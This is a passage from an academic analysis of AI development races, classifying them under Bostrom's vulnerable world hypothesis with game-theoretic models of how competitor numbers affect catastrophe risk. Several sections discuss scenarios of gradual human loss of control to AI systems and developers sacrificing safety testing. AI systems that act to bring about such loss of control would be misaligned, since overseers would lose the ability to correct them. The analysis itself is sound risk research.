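The vulnerable world hypothesis is about capabilities that make devastation "extremely likely". A gamble with a 1 per cent chance of devastation will probably end well, so it does not seem to be the kind of danger the hypothesis describes.

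One reply is that the definition of Type-2a, unlike that of Type-1, does not include the words "extremely likely". It mentions only an ability and incentives to use it, so a race could satisfy the definition even if the hypothesis were false. However, this reply is rather technical, since Bostrom is interested in the types mainly as ways civilization might be devastated by default.

A race may involve many gambles. If each has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing devastation, 69 gambles make devastation more likely than not, and 230 raise the chance to 90 per cent. Five developers who each took ten such gambles a year would reach 230 in less than five years. If each gamble had a 10 per cent chance, 22 would be enough to raise the overall chance to 90 per cent.

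In "Castle Bravissimo", however, the 1 per cent describes the scientists' ignorance of a fixed fact. Ten more years of study would have shown either that a nuclear explosion could not ignite the atmosphere or that it certainly would. If the first test left the atmosphere intact, further tests of similar bombs would add almost no risk, and the total would stay near 1 per cent however many bombs the world tested. The case that is supposed to explain how a risk can count as a Type-2a harm therefore never makes devastation extremely likely.

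AI probably falls between these two extremes. If all developers rely on the same safety method, launching a second system much like the first may add little risk. But developers are racing to build more capable systems, and a method that controls one generation could fail with the next. The chance of disaster at each launch could also be higher than 1 per cent. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, it depends on how much safety the winner has sacrificed to stay ahead.

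A long race could make devastation extremely likely, although a single 1 per cent gamble could not. Anyone who uses the race to support the vulnerable world hypothesis needs to argue that the total risk is high, not merely unacceptable.

### Whether an accident would be Type-0

A developer who devastated civilization by launching an unsafe system would have done so by accident, which sounds like Type-0. Vold and Harris distinguish accidental risks, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, from structural risks, in which a technology makes the political or military environment more dangerous. The case in endnote 29 has elements of both. The AI does something its developer did not intend, and the developer launched it early because of the competition.

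Under Bostrom's test, a catastrophe is Type-0 if the key actors would have gone ahead even with adequate coordination. If the five leading developers would agree to finish their safety work before launching, given an easy way to make a binding agreement, then a disaster caused by launching early is a coordination failure and belongs in Type-2a. Leaders and employees at several developers have said they would slow down if the others did. If all five would have launched anyway because they sincerely but wrongly believed the system was safe, the case is Type-0.

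Some mistakes are harder to classify, because a race can cause them. In an endnote, Bostrom says that the actors in a Type-0 case are normally responsible people who proceed after giving a new technology "an ordinary amount of scrutiny". Competition tends to reduce scrutiny. Suppose six more months of testing would have revealed a fatal flaw, but a company skipped it because a rival was about to launch. Its engineers didn't know about the flaw, but they would have known without the race, so the case is closer to Type-2a. A flaw that no ordinary testing could have revealed would be Type-0 even if it caused a disaster during a race.

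Well-coordinated developers might also knowingly accept a 1 per cent risk because they expected superintelligence to cure diseases or make them very rich. This would not be a coordination failure among the developers, but nearly everyone exposed to the risk would have had no say in the agreement.

Bostrom considers a similar problem in his "surprising strangelets" scenario. Officials who fund particle accelerators may care more about scientific curiosity, and less about safety, than the public that pays for them. Countries may also fund physics for prestige. Bostrom chose this example as a cleaner case of Type-0, but he treats these motives as coordination problems that complicate it. By the same reasoning, if five companies agreed to run a risk that the public would reject, their agreement alone would not make the disaster mere bad luck.

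### Whether any developer has the ability yet

Perhaps no current developer could devastate civilization, even by accident. None has done so, but this is only limited evidence. If each of the 44 models that Amar Ujala counted in 2026 had carried a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the most likely result would have been no catastrophe. If the chance had been 10 per cent per model, the probability of 44 safe releases would have been only about 1 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against a high risk per release but weak evidence against a low one. It is also a poor guide to the risk from future systems that are much more capable.

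A Type-2a vulnerability does not require that the ability to cause devastation exist now. Its definition begins with "some level of technology", and endnote 29 is about a situation that "could arise". Bostrom also describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. "Easy nukes" opens when someone discovers the easy method, and closes when protection becomes reasonably affordable or civilization loses the ability to make the bombs. If no developer can yet launch a devastating system, the Type-2a vulnerability has not opened, and today's companies are racing towards it.

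This reply makes the classification depend on a prediction. Vold and Harris point out that standard risk analysis is hard to apply to such events because they have no precedent, and they do not try to estimate probabilities. The premise about ability is therefore the weakest of the three. Someone who doubts that anyone will ever build such a system has no reason to accept that the race is Type-2a, however strong the competitive pressure is.

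### Harm that builds up

If AI devastates civilization, it might not be through a single launch. Kasirzadeh contrasts the decisive pathway with an "accumulative" one, in which smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience until a triggering event causes an unrecoverable collapse. She compares this with greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor but the total can be disastrous, and the same comparison is behind Type-2b.

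Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and criminals use household devices as entry points. Governments of all kinds use AI for mass surveillance, and automation has eliminated almost 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments struggling with crises at home cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

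The cyberattack sets off the collapse only because earlier harms have left the world so fragile, so this is not really a case in which k is 1. The attackers are more like the person who crosses the threshold in the disastrous private saving than like a state launching a nuclear first strike.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that may not need a trigger. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that give AI more control. As workers' wages shrink, governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits and have less reason to listen to citizens. Attempts to solve one problem can make another worse. For example, if the state supports people who have lost their jobs, they come to depend on a government they have less and less influence over. Throughout this process, each AI system might do exactly what its owner asked.

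*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also treats gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, because no single agent causes it through a single defining event. If AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe this way, the premise that one developer can devastate civilization alone is false, or at least irrelevant.

Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the accumulative scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues are rather unlikely to unfold as described. He says they consider only feedback that makes the risks worse. They depict societies that slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas he would expect people to interpret what was happening, organise and fight back.

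The criticism is partly right. A slow disaster gives people time to notice it, and the people it hurt first would include many angry workers and voters. But the criticism is a little unfair to both papers. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and says that researchers still need to find out when corrective feedback would no longer contain the damage. Kulveit and colleagues ask directly whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that they might not, because companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, and AI could help states suppress protest. Jedlička's objection is a reason to think accumulative devastation less likely, but it does not rule it out.

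The accumulative pathway also does not always raise k. Suppose developers compete by gradually cutting their safety testing. One drops a month of tests, its rivals do the same, and after several rounds one of them launches a system that devastates civilization. All of them contributed to the decline in standards, which made a dangerous launch more likely, but k remains 1 because that one launch was enough to cause the disaster.

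The objection is stronger when the harm adds up from many actors' contributions. If the damage comes from billions of people and organisations handing over their work and decisions to AI, the actors are the adopters, and the case fits Type-2b. But developers also do things their customers do not, such as deciding how manipulative their products are. Kulveit and colleagues note that developers also have a financial incentive to oppose some forms of regulation. One company might be unable to block effective laws or corrupt public debate by itself, but four or five together could.

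Suppose five developers contributed equally to a catastrophe that only just reached the threshold of 1.23 billion deaths. Each would be responsible for 246 million deaths. That is far more than "slightly damaging", and five is not "a great many actors", so the case does not fit Type-2b. It does not clearly fit Type-2a either, because none of the five could have devastated civilization alone. However, Bostrom did allow Type-2a to include regimes that reach the threshold only jointly.

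## How the number of competitors changes the risk in models of a race

If a single unsafe launch is enough to devastate civilization, k is 1 however many developers are racing. But n, the number of developers, may still affect how likely such a launch is. In most mathematical models of AI races, going from two competitors to ten changes the size of the danger but not its nature, and each extra competitor matters less than the one before. The exceptions mostly depend on quantities that nobody has measured.

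### A race with one winner

Bostrom's endnote 29 cites the 2016 journal version of a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) first published as a technical report, *Racing to the Precipice*. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions do not affect this probability because their systems never launch.

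The larger µ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is 10, a team that abandons all its precautions gains one point, while capabilities can differ by up to ten. If µ is 0.5, a team without precautions always beats a completely safe one, even one that is more capable.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams do not care who wins when e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

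Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then face the same decision, and Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, which here is a safety level that no team would gain by departing from on its own. They consider what happens if one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

1. The team's chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
2. If the team wins, its expected value is s, and if a rival wins, it is s(1 − e). The difference is se, so the team's expected gain from the extra chance of winning is εse/µ.
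3. The team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway. If it does, its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster, so the expected loss is ε/n.
4. In equilibrium, the gain equals the loss, which gives s = µ/(en). If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

The number of teams matters because of the third step. A team with nine rivals will probably lose, and its recklessness will do no harm if it loses. It therefore has less reason to be careful than a team with one rival, though the benefit of cutting corners is the same for both.

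The chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), so for a given µ it depends on the number of teams (n) multiplied by their enmity (e). Ten teams with an enmity of 0.5 are therefore as dangerous as five teams with an enmity of 1.

If each team knows only its own capability, the weaker teams take the risks, because they have little chance of winning otherwise. If every team knows everyone's capability, the leader only has to consider the team in second place. When the leader is ahead by Δ, the second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. This is not worth the risk if the leader's safety is Δ/e or lower, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if its lead is large enough. A leader with a narrow lead gives up most of its safety, much like the developer in endnote 29. Extra teams make narrow leads more common, since the average gap between the best two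 teams is µ/(n + 1).

With e = 1 and µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

When the teams have no information, the third team adds 33 percentage points to the risk, while the tenth adds about two. The jump from no risk to some risk is the closest thing here to a change in kind, but it need not happen at three teams. If µ were 12, even ten teams would all choose complete safety.

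In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought complete ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. Today developers can test the dozens of models their rivals release each year, though they know less about each other's unreleased systems. The two right-hand columns are therefore probably a better guide to the current race. They show more risk, since teams in this model are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability.

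### When more teams lower the risk

Extra teams can also make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. In this case, only teams with low capability take risks, and the more teams there are, the less likely the winner is to have low capability.

With an enmity of 0.5, a race among five teams is safer than a race between two when µ is above about 3.8. When µ is 5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five.

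When µ is 5, the risk with ten teams is 17 per cent. A team in a larger field needs a higher capability before it will choose complete safety: 1.5 if there are two teams, 3 if there are five, and 5.5 if there are ten. Even the most capable of ten teams therefore takes some risk when µ is 5. A field of ten becomes the safest of the three only at higher values of µ. When µ is 10, the risk is under 1 per cent in all three cases, so the difference hardly matters.

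Armstrong and colleagues conclude that splitting up teams would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. They expect that encouraging teams to merge would usually be more useful.

### Several launches instead of one

In this model, an extra team increases the risk only by changing how much safety the winner gives up. In reality, several developers might launch dangerous systems, and each launch might add its own risk. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

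With p at 5 per cent, the total risk is 14 per cent for three developers, 23 per cent for five and 40 per cent for ten. If one developer withdraws, the total falls by 4.5 percentage points in a race of three and by 3.2 points in a race of ten. Even the smaller reduction would prevent almost 39 million expected deaths if the disaster would kill 15 per cent of the world's population. A single withdrawal would reduce the total by less than one percentage point only if there were at least 33 developers.

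These figures depend heavily on the assumption that developers' failures are independent. Developers hire from the same pool of researchers and read many of the same papers, so their safety methods may share a flaw. The table compares independent failures with two other cases. In the middle case, there is a 2.5 per cent chance of a flaw that makes every system disastrous, and the rest of each developer's 5 per cent risk is independent. In the last case, all of the risk comes from a shared flaw.

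| Developers | Independent | Half shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% | 5% |

If the risk is fully shared, one developer's withdrawal achieves nothing as long as anyone else launches. That developer is like a driver who gives up her car, but k is still 1 because a single launch would be enough to cause the disaster.

The calculation also assumes that p stays the same as n grows, but Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to expect it to rise. Suppose three developers each carry a 3 per cent risk, but competition among ten would raise each developer's risk to 6 per cent. If failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure would rise from 9 per cent to 46 per cent, because there would be more developers and each would be more likely to fail.

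### Developers who mean well

Extra actors can increase the risk even if none of them is selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider agents who all want what is best for everyone and who can each take some action without the others' consent. Each agent estimates the action's value, with some random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. If the action is harmful, adding agents raises the chance that at least one of them will overestimate its value enough to act.

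In one of their examples, twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate aerosols. Nineteen decide against it and one decides in favour, so the planet cools.

The chance that at least one agent acts is again 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, where N is the number of agents, but p is now the chance that an agent wrongly judges a harmful action to be good. If the action's true value is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16 per cent. The chance that someone acts is then 29 per cent with two agents, about 50 per cent with four and 82 per cent with ten.

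AI developers could be in this position if they honestly disagreed about whether a system was safe. The most optimistic of them would launch first, and its optimism might be mistaken. Less enmity would not solve this problem, because well-meaning developers who have to estimate the risk can still get it wrong. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams without enmity choose complete safety, but they know exactly how much risk each safety level carries.

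Bostrom and colleagues show that agents can correct for the curse by demanding stronger evidence as their number grows. In one version of their model, a lone agent should act if the estimated value is above 0, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two agents and to 1 for each of four. So the effect is large enough to matter even with only a few agents. A majority vote among five agents also comes close to the best possible result.

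The same problem arises when any one agent can block something that needs everyone's agreement, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. Suppose a pause in AI development required every developer to take part, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The pause would fail 27 per cent of the time with three developers, 41 per cent with five and 65 per cent with ten.

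### Races within a larger population

Some later models use evolutionary game theory, in which players copy strategies that have worked well for others instead of calculating an equilibrium. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a population of 100 players who race in pairs or larger groups. Safe players give up some of their payoff in each round of development. Unsafe players keep that payoff and move faster, but they risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Conditionally safe players start out safe and switch if their opponents are unsafe.

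Much depends on how long the race lasts. When the final prize is close and far more valuable than the profits along the way, Han and colleagues find three possible outcomes, depending on the risk of disaster. If unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the group does better with everyone unsafe when the risk is below 33 per cent, and with everyone safe when it is higher. But even above 33 per cent, players may still learn to be unsafe. Safety spreads only if the risk is above 78 per cent with two players per race, or above 94 per cent with five. The same formula gives 98 per cent for ten.

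The 33 per cent boundary does not depend on the number of players. But with more players, there is a wider range of risks in which they race unsafely although they would all do better by being safe. A larger group is more likely to include at least one unsafe player, who will then win.

The lower boundary is a strange guide to policy if the disaster could devastate civilization. A 30 per cent chance of disaster is acceptable here because the calculation includes only the players' own gains and losses. In another version, a disaster also hurts the safe players in the same race, but both boundaries stay the same when the prize is close. Neither version counts losses to people outside the race, who would suffer most of the harm in a real catastrophe.

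In a long race, the profits from each round matter more than the final prize, and adding players can reverse whether safety is better for the group. The players divide a market of fixed size, but each safe player pays the full cost of its own precautions. In some of the simulations, the market is worth 6 per round and safety costs 1 per player, so six safe players would spend everything they earned on safety. With more than six, the group does better if everyone is unsafe, however likely a disaster is. The difference between two players and ten is therefore one of kind, but it results from assuming that the market does not grow.

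*The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) also uses a population of 100, but its members are individual researchers rather than developers. They work in groups of up to 20, such as laboratories or university departments. Each researcher decides whether to give up part of what she has to follow an ethical norm. Everyone in a group may suffer a loss unless enough of its members follow the norm. LaCroix and Mohseni conclude that cooperation is more likely in smaller groups, particularly when following the norm requires little sacrifice and people think too little cooperation would be very risky.

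A simple calculation with their payoffs shows one reason why group size might matter. A researcher's choice affects the outcome only if the group is exactly one cooperator short without her. Suppose half the group must cooperate, rounding up, and each of the others does so with probability one half. Her choice then has a 37.5 per cent chance of being decisive in a group of five and about an 18 per cent chance in a group of twenty. If she would certainly lose everything when the group failed, cooperating is worth as much as 37.5 per cent of what she has in the smaller group, but only about 18 per cent in the larger one.

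### Races between two states

Recent models often have only two players, usually states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, present the view they oppose as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this description is wrong. They argue that racing greatly increases the risk of catastrophe, even for the winner, and that the winner might not be able to dominate everyone else. Suppose these considerations reduced the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5. Racing would still be the best response to a rival who raced, but restraint would now be the best response to restraint. Each side would then have reason to reassure the other, which is easier with one rival than with nine.

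Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint, explore a wider range of possibilities. Two states each choose either to pause work on superintelligence or to race, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Their decisions depend on how far ahead the leader is, how valuable it is to win, how certain they are that they can build superintelligence, and how bad they think losing control of it would be. Roussel and colleagues allow the cost of losing control to exceed the whole benefit of winning safely. They find four "strategic worlds":

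- In Safe Harmony, both states fear catastrophe so much that each would rather pause.
- In Preemption, both race because they fear the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In Trust, each prefers a mutual pause to a mutual race, but will pause only if it expects the other to do so too.
- In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is ahead and afraid of catastrophe, while the state behind it races to catch up.

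A pause is possible under more conditions if the winner's prize is smaller or if there is moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. The figure of 15 per cent is based on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome such as permanent loss of human control. It is a reasonable guess, but nobody has measured the risk that racing adds.

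Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that more than two states matter in world politics, but they argue that two are enough for the model because computing power and talent are so concentrated. This is a reasonable simplification for states, but it leaves out the competition among American companies. Extra players would probably make Trust harder to maintain, because each would have to trust several rivals at once. They would also give a leader in Subversion more pursuers, any of which might race.

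### Which type the models resemble

Most of these models resemble Type-2a, because one actor's decision can be enough to cause the disaster and the number of actors affects only how likely the disaster is.

| Model | Actors | k | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Competing teams | 1 | Type-2a |
| Independent launches | Developers | 1 | Type-2a, if they have incentives to launch |
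| Bostrom and colleagues | Well-meaning agents | 1 | Type-2a, but without selfish motives |
| Han and colleagues | Players drawn from a population of 100 | 1, but only players lose | Neither |
| LaCroix and Mohseni | Researchers in groups of up to 20 | Varies | Type-2b, if many must defect |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Two actors, usually states | 1 | Type-2a |
| Roussel and colleagues | Two states | 1 | Type-2a, except in Safe Harmony |

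Safe Harmony is not a vulnerability, because the states could cause a catastrophe but have no incentive to risk it. Trust is closer to Bostrom's "safe first strike", where each side might act only because it fears the other will.

The model by LaCroix and Mohseni can resemble either type, depending on how many researchers have to cooperate. In a group of twenty, 11 defectors cause a failure if half the group must cooperate, but one is enough if everyone must. Even the case with 11 defectors is only a small-scale version of Type-2b, since 20 people are hardly "a great many actors" and the loss falls on their own group.

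The race described by Armstrong and colleagues would not become Type-2b even with a very large number of competitors, because whichever team won could still cause the disaster alone. With a million teams, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and one team's withdrawal would make almost no difference, so its members might feel as insignificant as drivers do. But each team would still be a powerful actor with ordinary incentives, and Bostrom's definition of Type-2a seems to allow for many such actors.

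### What the models cannot show about real firms

None of these models is evidence that one developer could devastate civilization. Armstrong and colleagues assume that an AI disaster is possible and becomes more likely as the winner takes fewer precautions. Someone who thinks AI is more likely to cause harm gradually, through the choices of millions of users, can accept their mathematics and still reject the Type-2a classification.

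The models also cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the present race is, because nobody knows the right values to put into them. For ten teams with an enmity of 1 that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent if µ is 1 and zero if µ is 10. It would be hard to find out which value is closer to the truth, since µ measures the benefit of skill relative to the benefit of cutting corners on a system that nobody has built yet.

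The teams in the model also all have the same enmity towards one another, whereas enmity between real developers varies. Google competes with Anthropic but has also invested in it, so it would presumably mind losing to Anthropic less than losing to OpenAI. A merger between two friendly companies might therefore reduce the risk less than one between bitter rivals, even though both would reduce n by one.

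All of these models also fix the number of competitors in advance, but the race can change that number. A valuable prize attracts new developers, and the cost of training drives others out. If a technical breakthrough made AI both cheaper to build and more dangerous, the number of developers and the risk might rise together even though the extra developers didn't cause the extra risk. Comparing periods with few and many developers would therefore not show how much the number of developers affects the risk.

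## Whether small groups need a category of their own

Five developers who could devastate civilization together, but not alone, fit neither Type-2a nor Type-2b as Bostrom defines them. A third category could cover them by including any small group whose members can see and respond to each other's actions, whether or not any member could cause the disaster alone.

The main argument for this category is that actors in a small group make decisions differently from actors in a large one. A developer with four rivals cares a great deal about what each of them does, and they care about what it does, whereas a driver has no reason to care whether one particular stranger drives to work.

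### Olson's three kinds of group

Mancur Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, studied groups whose members share an interest in some collective good, such as farmers who want a favourable law or firms that want higher prices. Members who contribute nothing can still enjoy the good, so rational and self-interested people may fail to provide it even when all of them want it. Olson thought that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the group, and he distinguished three kinds:

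- In a privileged group, at least one member gains enough from the good to provide it even if that member has to pay the whole cost.
- In an intermediate group, no member gains that much, but the group is small enough for members to notice whether the others are helping.
- In a latent group, one member's help makes no noticeable difference to any other member, so nobody reacts when someone fails to contribute.

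Olson expected that privileged groups would usually get what they want. He thought latent groups would fail unless someone punished members who did not contribute or rewarded those who did. He called the result for intermediate groups "indeterminate".

If one member of a small organisation stops paying its share, the costs rise noticeably for the others. They may then stop paying too, in which case everyone loses the good. A member who foresees this might keep paying, but it might also gamble that the others will carry on without it. Olson compared this with an oligopoly, a market with so few firms that each one's decisions noticeably affect the others. A petrol station that cuts its prices has to consider whether the station across the road will do the same, whereas a wheat farmer can sell an extra tonne without other farmers noticing.

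If the collective good is safety, the drivers in "worse global warming" are a latent group. Frontier developers look more like an intermediate group, because if one of five developers began releasing models much faster by testing them less, the other four would soon notice.

But Olson's categories do not match Bostrom's, because Olson asks who would provide a benefit and Bostrom asks who could cause a disaster. The two superpowers in "safe first strike" also form an intermediate group, because neither can guarantee peace alone and each watches the other closely. A category for intermediate groups would therefore include Bostrom's main example of Type-2a as well as the cases his definitions leave out.

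### The gap between Type-2a and Type-2b

The gap is easier to see in a grid of n, the number of actors, against k, the number needed for devastation.

| | k is 1 | k is more than 1, up to hundreds | k is in the billions |
|---|---|---|---|
| n is small | Type-2a: "safe first strike" | No clear type: five developers, any three of whom are enough | Impossible |
| n is very large | Type-1: a pathogen that kills billions after one release | Type-1: "easy nukes" | Type-2b: the disastrous private saving |

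One cell is impossible because k cannot be larger than n. The grid also leaves out motives, which Bostrom uses to separate Type-1 from the others.

In a small group with k above 1, each actor has to consider how many others will act, because that determines the effect of its own action. The actors in "easy nukes" don't face this strategic problem, even though k is in the hundreds. Bostrom points out in an endnote that the hundreds of people who each destroy a city don't need to coordinate. Each has private reasons to do it and would probably do it whatever the others did.

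Although most models of AI races assume that one unsafe launch is enough, k could be higher if society had backups, so this cell may not be empty. Suppose banks, hospitals and power grids all ran on AI systems from five developers and could switch suppliers when a system failed. They might cope with losing one or two suppliers but not three at once.

### Five developers and one safety standard

Suppose each of these five developers follows a costly safety standard that stops its system from failing. If three or more drop the standard, civilization is devastated. If two or fewer drop it, nothing terrible happens. Dropping the standard is worth 1 to a developer, and devastation would cost it 10. Its best choice then depends on what the other four do:

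| Others who drop the standard | Payoff from keeping it | Payoff from dropping it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 1 | Drop |
| 2 | 0 | −9 | Keep |
| 3 or 4 | −10 | −9 | Drop |

If everyone keeps the standard, any developer can gain by dropping it, so this does not last. There are two kinds of Nash equilibrium in which each developer makes a definite choice. In one, all five drop the standard, because no single developer can prevent the disaster by returning to it. In the other, two drop it and three keep it. Each of the three would rather be one of the two, but knows that a third developer dropping the standard would cause the disaster.

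There are ten ways to choose the two developers who drop the standard, and the developers would disagree about which two it should be. One of them might announce that it was dropping the standard and dare the rest to object. If three did this at once, each hoping another would back down, they could cause devastation that none of them wanted.

A real developer would have to guess what its rivals will do. Suppose it thinks that each of the other four has the same independent chance, q, of dropping the standard. Its own choice matters only if exactly two of them drop it, which has probability 6q²(1 − q)². Keeping the standard is worthwhile if this probability is above 10 per cent, because the loss from devastation is ten times the gain from dropping the standard. That happens when q is between about 15 and 85 per cent. Outside that range, the developer will drop the standard, either because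 it expects its rivals to be careful enough to make this safe or because it expects them to be so reckless that disaster seems inevitable.

Group size matters because it affects how likely one actor is to be decisive. If the number of other developers who drop the standard is equally likely to be anything from zero to four, the fifth developer has a one in five chance of being decisive. In the disastrous private saving example, a similar assumption gave each person a chance of one in 8.2 billion. A one in five chance of losing 10 is worse than forgoing a gain of 1, so the developer has a selfish reason to keep the standard, while the person saving money has practically none.

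The value of k matters too. If one unsafe system were enough, a developer that expected everyone else to keep the standard would also keep it, so universal safety would be an equilibrium. If k is 3, two developers can free ride, and the group has a reason to fight over which two. This seems the best argument for separating the gap from the rest of Type-2a.

However, the example assumes that the developers have a lot to lose. Suppose three unsafe systems had only a 5 per cent chance of causing devastation, and each developer considered only its own losses. The expected loss to each would be 0.5, less than the gain from dropping the standard. All five would drop it and be better off by 0.5 each, while the rest of the world bore most of the risk. Even perfect monitoring of each other would not help, because the developers would have no shared interest in stopping.

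### How many developers would have to hold back

Thomas Schelling (1973), in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, studied choices whose results depend on how many others make the same choice, such as a hockey player's decision whether to wear a helmet. He extended the prisoner's dilemma to larger groups. In his version, each person does better by not showing restraint, whatever the others do, but benefits when more of the others show it.

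Schelling asked how large a coalition must be for its members to gain by restraining themselves even if nobody else joins. The members are better off than if nobody held back, though the free riders outside do better still. He called this minimum size k, but k means something different in the grid, so m is a better label here.

The five developers are not quite in Schelling's dilemma, since each would rather keep the standard if exactly two others dropped it. We can still find m, which is 3. When all five drop the standard, each gets −9. If two return to it, three unsafe systems remain, and the two get −10 each. If three return to it, they prevent the disaster and get 0 each, while the other two get 1 each.

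It is a coincidence that k is also 3. With the same payoffs, the two numbers move in opposite directions:

| Unsafe developers needed for devastation (k) | Smallest coalition that gains by restraint (m) | Olson's type of group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Intermediate |
| 2 | 4 | Intermediate |
| 3 | 3 | Intermediate |
| 4 | 2 | Intermediate |
| 5 | 1 | Privileged |

If k is 5, a single careful developer can save everyone, and it would be better off doing so even if it bore the burden alone. Olson notes that even a privileged group can fail if each member mistakenly leaves the job to someone else, though he doubts that everyone would keep making that mistake.

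At the other extreme, when k is 1, a coalition needs all five developers. Olson thought a need for unanimity makes agreement harder, because each member can hold out for a larger share of the benefits. He found this problem in cartels, where one firm outside the agreement can expand and take the other firms' customers. He added that a holdout does less damage if its costs rise steeply as it expands. Similarly, a developer that refused to join might gain little at first if it had no spare chips, but when k is 1 it could still cause the catastrophe.

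Unlike k, m depends on how much a developer gives up by keeping the standard. Suppose each developer gained 12 by dropping it and would still lose 10 from devastation. If all five dropped it, each would come out 2 ahead, so no coalition could gain by keeping it, but three unsafe systems would still be enough for devastation. A change in the market could therefore make cooperation pointless for the developers without making their systems any more dangerous.

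Adding developers also makes cooperation harder for some purposes than for others. Schelling contrasts whalers who limit their catch with whalers who pay for a lighthouse. Enough unrestrained whalers can ruin the stock however many others hold back, whereas a fixed number of ship owners can afford a lighthouse no matter how many others use it for free. The safety standard resembles the limit on whaling. If any three unsafe systems would cause devastation, a group of five needs three careful members to avoid it, and a group of ten needs eight. A safety method that anyone could use would be more like the lighthouse. If five developers could profitably share the cost of inventing it, they could do so whether or not another five existed.

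### Where "few" ends

Olson gave no maximum size for an intermediate group, but he collected some evidence about committees. John James had found that groups that took action tended to be smaller than groups that did not. In a large bank, the first kind averaged 6.5 members and the second 14. Subcommittees averaged 5.4 members in the US Senate and 7.8 in the House of Representatives. In A. Paul Hare's experiments with boys, groups of five generally performed better than groups of twelve. This is fairly weak evidence about AI developers, since members of a committee work for the same institution and do not usually try to put one another out of business.

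Reinhard Selten (1973), in *A simple model of imperfect competition*, gave a more exact answer in his subtitle, "where 4 are few and 6 are many". Selten wanted the difference between small and large groups to be a conclusion of his model, not an assumption. The model has three stages:

1. Each firm decides whether to take part in talks about a cartel, without knowing what the other firms will decide.
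2. The participants propose limits on how much each will sell. A set of limits becomes binding if all the firms it covers have proposed it.
3. Everyone learns the result, and each firm decides how much to sell.

Firms in the cartel cannot break a binding limit, but a firm can stay out of the talks and still benefit from the higher price.

A calculation from Selten's assumptions about costs and demand shows why the number of firms matters. Suppose the most the firms could earn together is 100. If they all join a cartel, they split the 100 equally. If one of three or more firms stays out while the rest form a cartel, the outsider earns 25, however many rivals it has.

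| Firms | Profit for each if all join | Profit for one firm that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 25 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 |
| 5 | 20 | 25 |
| 6 | 17 | 25 |

In Selten's model, no firm gains by leaving a complete cartel when there are four firms or fewer. With five, a firm earns more by staying out, but a cartel of four is still slightly better for its members than no cartel, so each firm would like the other four to form it. If each of the five firms joins at random with the same equilibrium probability, a useful cartel forms about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 1 per cent for six firms. The dividing line in the model is five firms, which is roughly the number of American frontier developers.

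We shouldn't read much into that, because Selten's firms all have the same costs and can make binding agreements. Without such agreements, cooperation may fail in smaller groups.

Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler tested this in "Two Are Few and Four Are Many" (2004). Participants acted as firms in markets of two, three, four or five. They repeatedly chose how much to produce, and higher total production lowered the price. On a scale where 100 is total production when competition has eliminated all profit, a perfect cartel in a market like Selten's would produce 50. The table compares the equilibrium for firms that do not cooperate with the experimental results.

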